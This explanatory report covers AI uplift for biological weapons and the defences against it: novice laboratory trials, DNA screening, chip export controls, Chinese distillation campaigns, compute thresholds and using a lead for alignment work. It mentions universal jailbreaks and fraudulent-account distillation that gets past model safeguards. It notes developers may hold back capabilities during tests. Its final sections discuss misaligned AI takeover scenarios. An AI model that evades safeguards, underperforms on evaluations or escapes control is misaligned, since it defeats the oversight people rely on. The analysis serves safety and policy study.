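When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with only a basic scientific education to make and use biological weapons. Anthropic had not shown that the model could do this, but it strengthened its safeguards. *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (Adler, 2025) reports that the company made the model refuse questions about such weapons and added defences against "universal jailbreaks", which are ways of phrasing requests that unlock many forbidden answers at once. The company also said it had more than 100 security controls, partly to stop terrorist groups from stealing the model's weights.

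That July, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

Other developers have since added protections. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, Anthropic was checking content in real time and restricting some uses, Google DeepMind had set formal capability thresholds that call for extra protection, and Meta said its Muse Spark model refused 98% of requests about biological weapons. Meta's figure is hard to compare with anyone else's because refusal rates depend heavily on how hard testers try to get around the refusals.

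The monitoring does find worrying users. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, published in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the work, though no law required it to. Scientists need less basic help than novices and could do more with advanced help.

Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities, thought Anthropic had set a fairly high standard. But he found it unclear whether the company had pushed Opus 4 to its limits in testing, and it appeared to have loosened its security commitments just before the release. He was more concerned that all of this was voluntary, since a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

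### What novices can do with AI

The largest published laboratory trial ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but they used harmless stand-ins. Staff gave participants safety training and a short course on using AI, but did not teach them laboratory technique.

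Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, so there was no sign that AI helped people finish. It did seem to help them get further, as the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in keeping cells alive, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance.

Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35. AI could therefore have lowered the success rate by about a third or more than doubled it, but a much larger increase is unlikely.

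Fewer participants finished than the trial's designers had expected (about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group), so a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, so it did not test whether a novice could obtain them. An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also found no significant difference, but had only ten participants.

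Studies of biology tasks done on a computer show much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions and design problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval: 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests the novices were not getting the most out of them.

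Nearly 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This is weak evidence about the protections Anthropic introduced with Opus 4, because only 11% of participants used that model.

AISI found a similar effect on written plans. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reports that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet. The Massachusetts trial showed that a workable plan is still far from a finished product.

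Many people attribute the difference between the computer and laboratory results to tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to learn from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice was also to blame. Their team, from the nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed the trial's AI conversations and laboratory notebooks to examine one planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded.

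The success rate for the practical part may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. The 29 may also have been better than average at laboratory work, so the higher figure could overstate the rate for everyone else. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and give better answers to badly written questions. A repeat of the trial could well show a larger effect.

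None of these trials tested trained biologists in a laboratory. Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with only the internet, although even their best plans were not fully workable.

### A "DeepSeek for bioweapons"

A week after the release of Opus 4, Adler warned in Lawfare that other developers would soon have equally capable models and that one of them might publish the weights. As a precedent, he cited DeepSeek-R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 about four months after o1's preview. He wrote that copying o1's general reasoning had posed little specific danger, but that copying Opus 4's biological abilities might be dangerous.

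Adler chose DeepSeek as his example because it publishes its weights and is outside American jurisdiction. Anthropic's leaders called DeepSeek's early-2025 model the most concerning they had tested, because it had few if any guardrails on sensitive questions about biological weapons. The model was not yet highly capable in the subject. Adler acknowledged that Anthropic had some incentive to criticise a competitor.

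He wanted laws requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities, possibly with a minimum testing period so that careful companies would not fall behind. He also wanted the United States and China to agree on limits, since neither can control what the other's companies publish. He thought an American lead would not solve the problem, because Chinese developers would reach the same abilities soon afterwards.

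The evidence on open-weight models has improved since then but is still thin. SaferAI said that GLM-5.2, which refused none of its biology tasks, is only a few months behind the best closed models. If that is right, people could probably download a model with at least Opus 4's biological knowledge by June 2026, 13 months after Adler's warning. However, CAISI did not check whether GLM-5.2's biology answers were correct. Meta mentions testing whether Llama 4 would help with such weapons but did not publish the results.

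An open-weight model at the level of Opus 4 may not be very dangerous. Participants in the Massachusetts trial could use Opus 4 without safety filters, which is roughly what such a model would offer, and few of them finished the work. Adler's argument is stronger for the models of 2026, which make fewer mistakes. Open-weight equivalents of those models could arrive before anyone has run another large laboratory trial, since Hong and colleagues took almost six months after their last session just to publish the results.

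### Materials, skill and intent

Some specialists think the remaining barriers are strong. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists think present measures are sufficient. CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that AI can supply information but not materials, a laboratory or repeated physical experiments. In August 2026 scientists reported using AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of nearly 300 designs worked. CSIS notes that the work required expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory testing. It worries more about well-equipped laboratories and technically capable insiders, who already have most of what they need.

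Adler concedes that few people want to harm others with biological weapons, and that obtaining materials may turn out to be harder than obtaining knowledge. But Anthropic's tests had covered acquiring materials, and he does not think it wise to assume that the company was wrong.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people rely too much on a lack of practical skill to prevent biological misuse. They separate basic techniques, which people can learn in days with supervision or weeks without it, from the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. American universities award over 130,000 degrees in biology and related sciences a year, so many people already have the basic skills. In the Massachusetts trial, nine of the 153 novices across both groups completed the core tasks within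 eight weeks. Inexperience therefore won't stop everyone, but most of the novices failed even with a laboratory and materials provided.

The existence of other barriers does not make AI's help harmless. Suppose *N* people try to make a weapon in a year, each has a chance *m* of getting the materials, and those who get them have a chance *k* of completing the laboratory work. The expected number who succeed is

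N × m × k

If AI doubles *k*, this number doubles for any *m* above zero, but a measure that halves *m* would cancel the increase. If AI multiplies *k* by 1.32, Hong and colleagues' central estimate, controls on materials would have to reduce *m* by 24% to offset AI's help. At the top of their range, 2.35, the controls would have to reduce *m* by 57%. Better models could raise these figures, and AI might also help people find materials or encourage more people to try.

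The calculation supports CSIS's recommendation to protect the physical barriers that still matter, but it also counts against the view that these barriers make safeguards on models unnecessary. It cannot show how large the danger is, because nobody has a good estimate of *N* or *m*.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies make DNA to order for researchers, who use it to develop medicines and study disease. Before turning a digital sequence into physical DNA, a company can screen the order by comparing it with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and by checking who the customer is.

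In the United States, screening of synthetic DNA orders was voluntary for years. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes it a condition of federal research funding. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by the security nonprofit NTI, explains that anyone receiving federal funds for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders above a short minimum length, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

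The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a laboratory. New ones must block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

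The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. Many suppliers may screen everyone because that is simpler than separating federal customers from the rest, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A buyer who wants to avoid checks needs only one supplier that doesn't make them, so the remaining gaps matter more than average coverage suggests.

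Outside experts welcomed the policy but found other weaknesses. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought that some important terms were still vague and that the minimum length left a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use. It only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure that NIST would get enough money to do its part.

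Congress could extend screening to every customer. The Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would require the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules. Senators Cotton, a Republican, and Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 January 2026, and the Senate sent it to committee. The House has its own bill. NTI wants Congress to combine the two and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027, with rules due within a year. Even on that schedule, the rules might not exist until 2028. Until Congress acts, a future president can change the policy.

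Suppliers in other countries matter too, because DNA is easy to ship. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the UK, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to keep selling to American customers.

Better AI may also make screening less reliable. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write that many current screening systems may need further work because of new laboratory methods and more capable AI agents. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, funds work on DNA security. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It is optimistic about improved screening, but says it would give screening lower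 priority if technology made it much less effective. It has started work on other places where misuse might show up, such as contract laboratories.

### How the defences compare with the lag

The American screening policy has a fixed timetable. How long the other defences take depends on what a country already has in place, so the table describes what takes the time. The last column assumes that a government starts from its present position when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, and has four to seven months before an open-weight model has the same ability. That range comes from AISI's measurements of hacking ability, because there are no equivalent measurements for biology.

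| Defence | What takes the time | Ready within four to seven months? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Writing the rules, testing screening systems and certifying suppliers: 340 days from the policy's publication to full force | No, though suppliers that already screen could update their lists |
| Early detection | Setting up sampling sites, laboratories and agreements to share results | Only by adding tests to an existing network |
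| Protective equipment | Manufacturing, storing and distributing it | Only from existing stocks or spare factory capacity |
| Cleaner indoor air | Fitting equipment in one building after another | Perhaps in a few priority buildings |
| Broad-spectrum vaccines and drugs | Research, clinical trials and manufacturing | No, unless trials are nearly complete |

To be ready by the time an open-weight equivalent of a closed model appears, a defence that takes *D* days must begin at least *D* − *L* days before the closed model's release, where *L* is the lag between the two models in days. With a 12-month lag, a government could publish a 340-day screening policy on the day the closed model came out and finish 25 days before the open-weight equivalent. With a lag of seven months, or about 210 days, it would have to publish the policy 130 days before the closed model came out. With a four-month lag,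 this rises to 220 days, and with no lag, to 340.

These figures don't include the time needed to write a policy. The White House published this one 15 months after the deadline set by an executive order. It will take full effect in October 2027, 29 months after Anthropic's warning about Opus 4.

That warning was useful for planning because it came before anyone had shown the model was dangerous. Toner likewise thought the adaptation buffer for biology had already begun. A buffer that starts with an early warning can be much longer than the lag. In the 18 months after Anthropic's warning, the United States produced a screening policy that is not yet fully in force. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the administration is also reviving biosecurity work, years after cutting the departments responsible for it.

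### Defences that don't depend on the attacker's model

Protective equipment and clean air work the same way regardless of which AI model an attacker used, if any. A good respirator filters particles from the air even if nobody has identified the pathogen. Ventilation and air filters also protect people who don't know there is a threat, and they reduce the spread of ordinary diseases even when there is no attack. These defences mainly help against airborne pathogens, and a respirator protects only people who have one and wear it properly.

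Early detection doesn't depend on the attacker's model either, but it helps only if someone can act on the result. Detecting an outbreak a few weeks sooner is worth much more if hospitals already have equipment and staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system structurally unable to detect and respond to some kinds of threat. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) say Covid-19 exposed failures in existing monitoring, and call for systems that are always ready.

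The usefulness of vaccines and drugs depends more on which pathogen the attacker chooses. A broad-spectrum drug may work against a family of viruses but not against pathogens outside it. Researchers can start work on such drugs, and on factories that can switch quickly between products, before they know which pathogen will appear. But they usually have to identify a particular pathogen before they can develop a vaccine for it.

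Screening is also useful no matter which model advised the attacker, because many routes to a weapon still require a physical order. Unlike a respirator, though, screening has to improve as AI does, since a better model might help someone get an order past it. It also can't stop people from obtaining pathogens without synthetic DNA. Gronvall therefore calls it one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparation, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

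Governments have to start work on stockpiles, air filters, monitoring networks and screening laws before a dangerous ability appears. By putting safeguards on hosted models and removing dangerous material from training data, developers can delay misuse while governments build these defences. If the lag fell to zero, developers could no longer delay misuse by restricting their own models, and people would have only the defences already in place.

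## Chip controls, compute thresholds and limits on copying models

Because stockpiles and screening laws take longer to prepare than the lag lasts, governments and developers have also tried to lengthen it. Export controls on chips slow down rivals that train their own models. Security around stored weights makes them harder to steal, and limits on distillation stop rivals from using a hosted model's answers as training data. Laws that apply above a set amount of training compute don't stop rivals from getting an equivalent model, but they do depend on a lead, because they cover dangerous models only while those models take a lot of compute to train.

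### The American chip rules

The US Commerce Department has been tightening controls on advanced AI chips for China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries. A rule of 19 November 2026 limits such rentals (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or parent is in China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so a Chinese company can rent roughly 760 of them, in one data centre or several linked ones, before the rule applies. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments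 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear chips sent there end up in China. American companies operating in those countries are exempt.

Although 760 chips is a tiny allowance for a frontier developer, it is ample for reproducing an older ability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 operations. Running at 40% of their rated speed, 760 H200s would take about five months to perform that many. If the compute needed for the same ability has fallen sixfold a year since R1 came out, those chips could now train a model that matches R1 in under a week.

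Smuggling weakens the controls further. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be about a million chips.

### Have the controls widened the gap?

Chinese developers are short of compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. Part of that gap exists because American companies have more money, so it doesn't measure the effect of chip controls.

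The capability gap has changed much less. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by between four and 14 months since 2023, and by seven on average. In April 2026 it judged that neither the compute gap nor the capability gap had changed much, although Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder and chief scientist, had said the capability gap might be widening.

The gap has held steady, so the evidence doesn't show that the controls have widened it. They may well have kept it from closing, or they may have had little effect. It's hard to tell which, because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built with unlimited chips. The November rule is too recent to have affected any of these measurements.

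### Protecting stored weights

Stealing the weights is the main way to copy a model that outsiders can't query, so securing the weights matters most for the models a developer holds back. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public.

The size of the weights gives defenders some protection because large files take longer to copy. Copying a model as large as Kimi K3, at 2.8 terabytes, takes about six hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights to 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take 26 days, giving staff more time to notice. This limit doesn't stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a disk.

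The US government had planned to control exports of some model weights too. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export category for them, but in May 2025 officials said they would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule abolished the category. Licensing could have controlled lawful transfers but would not have prevented theft.

Good security also doesn't keep a method secret for long. After OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers produced similar models within months. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months of its release.

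### Accusations of copying in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies using IP addresses, shared payment methods and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

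By September Anthropic had identified further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, and gave figures for five of them. They cover different periods, so the daily averages are easier to compare:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
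| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers.

The same month, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published their own advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It named six companies and called distillation the "core" of their development strategy. OpenAI then accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

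China's commerce ministry rejected the agencies' claims as groundless. A spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened retaliation if Washington used it as a pretext for suppressing Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

The agencies' advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but neither Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor GPT-5 had been released by then. The advisory may be referring to later updates of DeepSeek's models, but in that case its dates are wrong. Anthropic's account is more detailed, but outsiders can't inspect the company's logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

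Chinese documents provide independent evidence that the practice is common. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and other records. In one project, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. This is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to train competing models.

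### How much of the catch-up does copying explain?

An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. An Anthropic representative called the gains from distillation "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but said the company could not measure them precisely.

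Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar ability with several times less compute, which is not enough to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, a version with 32 billion weights scored 62% on graduate-level science questions and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%, compared with 72% for R1. Distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens of its output, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

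By a rough calculation, if the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about 15 months behind. A seven-month gap corresponds to only 2.8 times less compute, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 unexplained for Chinese developers. If the compute needed falls 20-fold a year, the same developer should be only nine months behind, and the unexplained factor is 1.7. Distillation could account for either factor, but so could smuggled chips, copied ideas or better research.

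The sceptical case comes from *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that itself trains on other models' output. The paper argues that distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point, and that the big gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the model learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 this way without the distilled start. Chinese companies could also pay Chinese experts to write the examples, as American companies pay theirs.

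This is good evidence that Chinese progress would continue without distillation. But starting without distillation was less efficient, and inefficiency is a bigger problem for companies that are short of chips. Reinforcement learning can also involve copying. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for this kind of training and that Alibaba used Claude to help build its training environments.

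How much copying contributes also varies from model to model. The agencies' advisory says that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Fable 5 came out 37 days before Kimi K3, and Anthropic had suspended it for about half that time. Moonshot could have used it to refine Kimi K3 late in training, but not to build most of the model.

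The case of GLM-5.3 is more worrying for safety because copying may have helped end the head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders. According to Anthropic, Z.ai built hacking challenges from public records of software flaws before releasing the model, and collected a leading American model's solutions to them. GLM-5.3 then matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, though Anthropic doesn't say how much the solutions improved GLM-5.3.

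### Limits on distillation

Anthropic now uses filters to look for distillation, asks suspicious customers to prove their identity, and shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full text. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that, in early results from October, these measures cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99% and blocked fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests.

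Those figures cover only Anthropic's models. Z.ai had first tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, but the safeguards spoiled the results, so it switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model. The whole industry is therefore protected only about as well as the least protected model that is good enough to copy. American agencies want developers and cloud companies to share what they detect and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

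In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubts that such measures can do much, because distillation relies on a much larger grey market. Resellers sell students, programmers and companies in China access to American models, often for 70% to 90% less than the official price. They provide foreign phone numbers and fake documents, and sometimes recruit people in poor countries to pass identity checks in person. Some also sell their customers' conversations as training data, so a developer can distil a model without opening an account.

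Uren thinks penalties aimed at particular companies would be a better deterrent, but the US government has been reluctant to damage its relations with China. In June 2026 it was reportedly about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but did not go ahead.

### Why closing one route may buy little

Suppose would-be misusers can get a substitute by developing their own, copying one or using a rival's open release, at invented rates of 1.0, 0.6 and 1.4 a year. Commey's model adds such rates together, which here gives 3.0 a year and an average wait of four months.

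| Measure | Remaining rate per year | Average time to a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 4 months |
| Halve the rate of own development | 2.5 | 4.8 months |
| End copying | 2.4 | 5 months |
| Prevent the open release | 1.6 | 7.5 months |
| End copying and prevent the open release | 1.0 | 12 months |

Ending copying altogether, which nobody knows how to do, adds one month. Copying would have been the first route to succeed only 20% of the time, and in most of those cases another route would have succeeded soon afterwards. Each measure adds more time when the other routes are closed too. If a government has already prevented the open release, for example, ending copying adds four and a half months.

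The same measure also adds less time as the lag shrinks. Suppose copying contributes 0.6 a year to the total rate. If the total were 1.0 a year, the average wait would be 12 months, and ending copying would add 18 months. If the total were 12 a year, the average wait would be one month, and ending copying would add less than two days.

In practice, the routes aren't fully independent, so a measure can be more valuable than it looks in the table. For example, distilled data helps a rival train the model it later publishes. If ending copying also slowed the other two routes by a fifth, the average wait would rise to 6.3 months instead of five. Chip controls may have a similar effect. Anthropic argues that they also slow distillation, because collecting data at scale and training on it both take chips.

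### Laws that select models by training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and places extra duties on the developers of such models. State laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10^26. Regulators like compute thresholds because developers can estimate their compute before training starts, and because small companies know that the rules don't apply to them.

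But the line stays still while the compute needed for a given ability falls. If an ability first takes F operations and the requirement shrinks by a factor of *g* each year, developers can reach it below a threshold T after

t = ln(F/T) / ln(g)

years. For an ability that first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations:

| Threshold | Time to slip below it, at 6-fold a year | At 20-fold a year |
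|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 10^25 | 23 months | 14 months |

A model trained with less compute than the EU's threshold may already have roughly matched one trained with more. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, OpenAI trained o1 with about 4 × 10^25 operations, four times the threshold. A few months later, DeepSeek roughly matched it with R1, which used less than half the threshold. Even some frontier models now fall below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used less than that.

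A law with a fixed compute threshold can therefore cover the first model with a dangerous ability but miss a later open-weight model with the same ability, which no one can withdraw once it is released. To keep covering that ability at the sixfold annual rate, legislators would have to lower a threshold of 10^25 operations to about 5 × 10^22 within three years. The law would then also apply to many small developers whose models are harmless.

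A capability-based trigger would apply the duties to any model that passed a specified test, such as completing a simulated attack on a company network. It would cover a dangerous model that was cheap to train and leave out a large harmless one. It would require reliable tests and a way to choose which of thousands of models to test. Developers would have a reason not to draw out their models' full abilities during testing, since a high score would bring new duties. And because a model can be tested only after at least some training, the trigger couldn't require a developer to protect the weights from the start.

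The two triggers work better together. A low compute threshold could determine which models need testing, and the test results could determine which duties apply. The EU's law already partly combines them, because the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent to those of models above it. Neither trigger binds a foreign developer that publishes weights from outside the law's jurisdiction, except by restricting its business in countries that have the law.

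### What the delay is worth, and what it costs

The best argument for these measures is that they could give a hospital a few extra months to install patches, or a government a few extra months to bring a DNA screening rule into force, before an open-weight model arrives.

Chip controls also burden friendly countries. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for chips worldwide, and allies, partners and industry protested until the government dropped it. The November rule covers fewer countries, but they include Singapore and Thailand, both American partners. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule took effect. Allies may be less willing to adopt common rules on DNA screening or AI testing with a government that has restricted their data centres.

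Export controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. A speaker in *Gwern on creating your own AI race* reports hearing from many people in China that the American restrictions have only helped Chinese companies. This claim is hearsay. Epoch AI expects Chinese chip production to remain a bottleneck for two or three years. After that, China is more likely to catch up. If it does, export controls would have much less effect on Chinese developers.

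None of these measures controls weights that people have already downloaded. Once an open-weight model matches a closed one, nobody has a reason to steal or distil the closed one for the abilities they share. Security still protects the developer's next model and stops intruders from tampering with the one its customers use. Chip controls still limit how many copies of the open model a rival can run and how quickly the rival can train a successor, but they do little against a criminal who needs only a few rented chips.

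## Spending a lead on alignment work

A developer with a lead over its rivals can also use that lead to slow down. When its models approach a dangerous level of ability, it can stop making them more capable and concentrate on alignment, which means making them reliably do what people intend. If it finishes before a rival reaches the same level, it can build more powerful systems with better reason to trust them.

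The relevant lead is the company's lead over its closest rival's best private model. That lead may be short, since Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were all within little more than four months of each other.

Alignment work needs lead time because nobody has solved alignment. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Marks, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned. He said the field had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He thought companies kept building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

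### From OpenAI's charter to AI 2027

OpenAI put an early form of the idea in its charter in 2018. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter suggests that this might happen once the other project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

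Such a promise gives the leader more time by removing one rival. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the other project deserved help, and the promise does not restrain any other competitors.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, a fictional American company with a lead of about two months over a Chinese rival finds signs that its best model is misaligned. In one ending, the company continues development, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it uses its lead to shut the model down, return to an older one and build safer successors whose reasoning people can read.

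Even in the hopeful ending, a two-month lead is not enough by itself, so the US government has to give the company most of its American competitors' computing power. The authors said this ending relied on optimistic assumptions about alignment and was not a recommendation.

### Greenblatt's plans for different leads

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sorted strategies by how much political support they need and how much time that support would buy. The table follows Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*:

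| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company | Almost no lead, and limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt personally estimated the risk of AI systems taking control from humans at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Time accounts for only part of the difference, because governments that could agree on Plan A would probably be more careful in other ways too. He nevertheless concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where people inside AI companies have the most influence.

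Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, later drafted a roadmap for Plan C, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises. They assume that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead. The company keeps improving its models until they can take over both AI research and safety research, then pauses until it trusts its AI systems enough to let them manage further development. Greenblatt and Larsen recommend using most of the lead for the pause but keeping some in reserve, because those systems will also need time to proceed carefully.

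Greenblatt and Larsen would pause this late because more capable models can do more of the safety work and researchers learn more from studying them. The company accepts extra danger by waiting. With a larger lead, it could slow down earlier. Slowing down early also gives up little of the lead if the rival's progress comes mostly from leaked models and methods, because the rival then slows down too.

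They call the roadmap a very rough draft and are not optimistic about it. They write that, arguably, "the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". They expect real companies to behave much less reasonably than the plan assumes.

### A three-month lead and six months of work

Suppose a company is three months ahead of its closest rival, and its alignment work would take six months at the normal pace. If the company stops improving its models to do this work, the work will be half done when the rival catches up.

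AI can change this by speeding up research. Let *L* be the lead in months at the rival's old pace, *r* the factor by which the rival's progress has sped up, and *s* the factor by which the leader's alignment work has sped up. The rival then catches up after L/r months. Alignment work that would take *W* months at the normal pace is finished in time if

s × L/r ≥ W

With a three-month lead and six months of work, alignment research has to speed up at least twice as much as the rival does:

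| Leader's alignment work | Rival's progress | Rival catches up after | Result |
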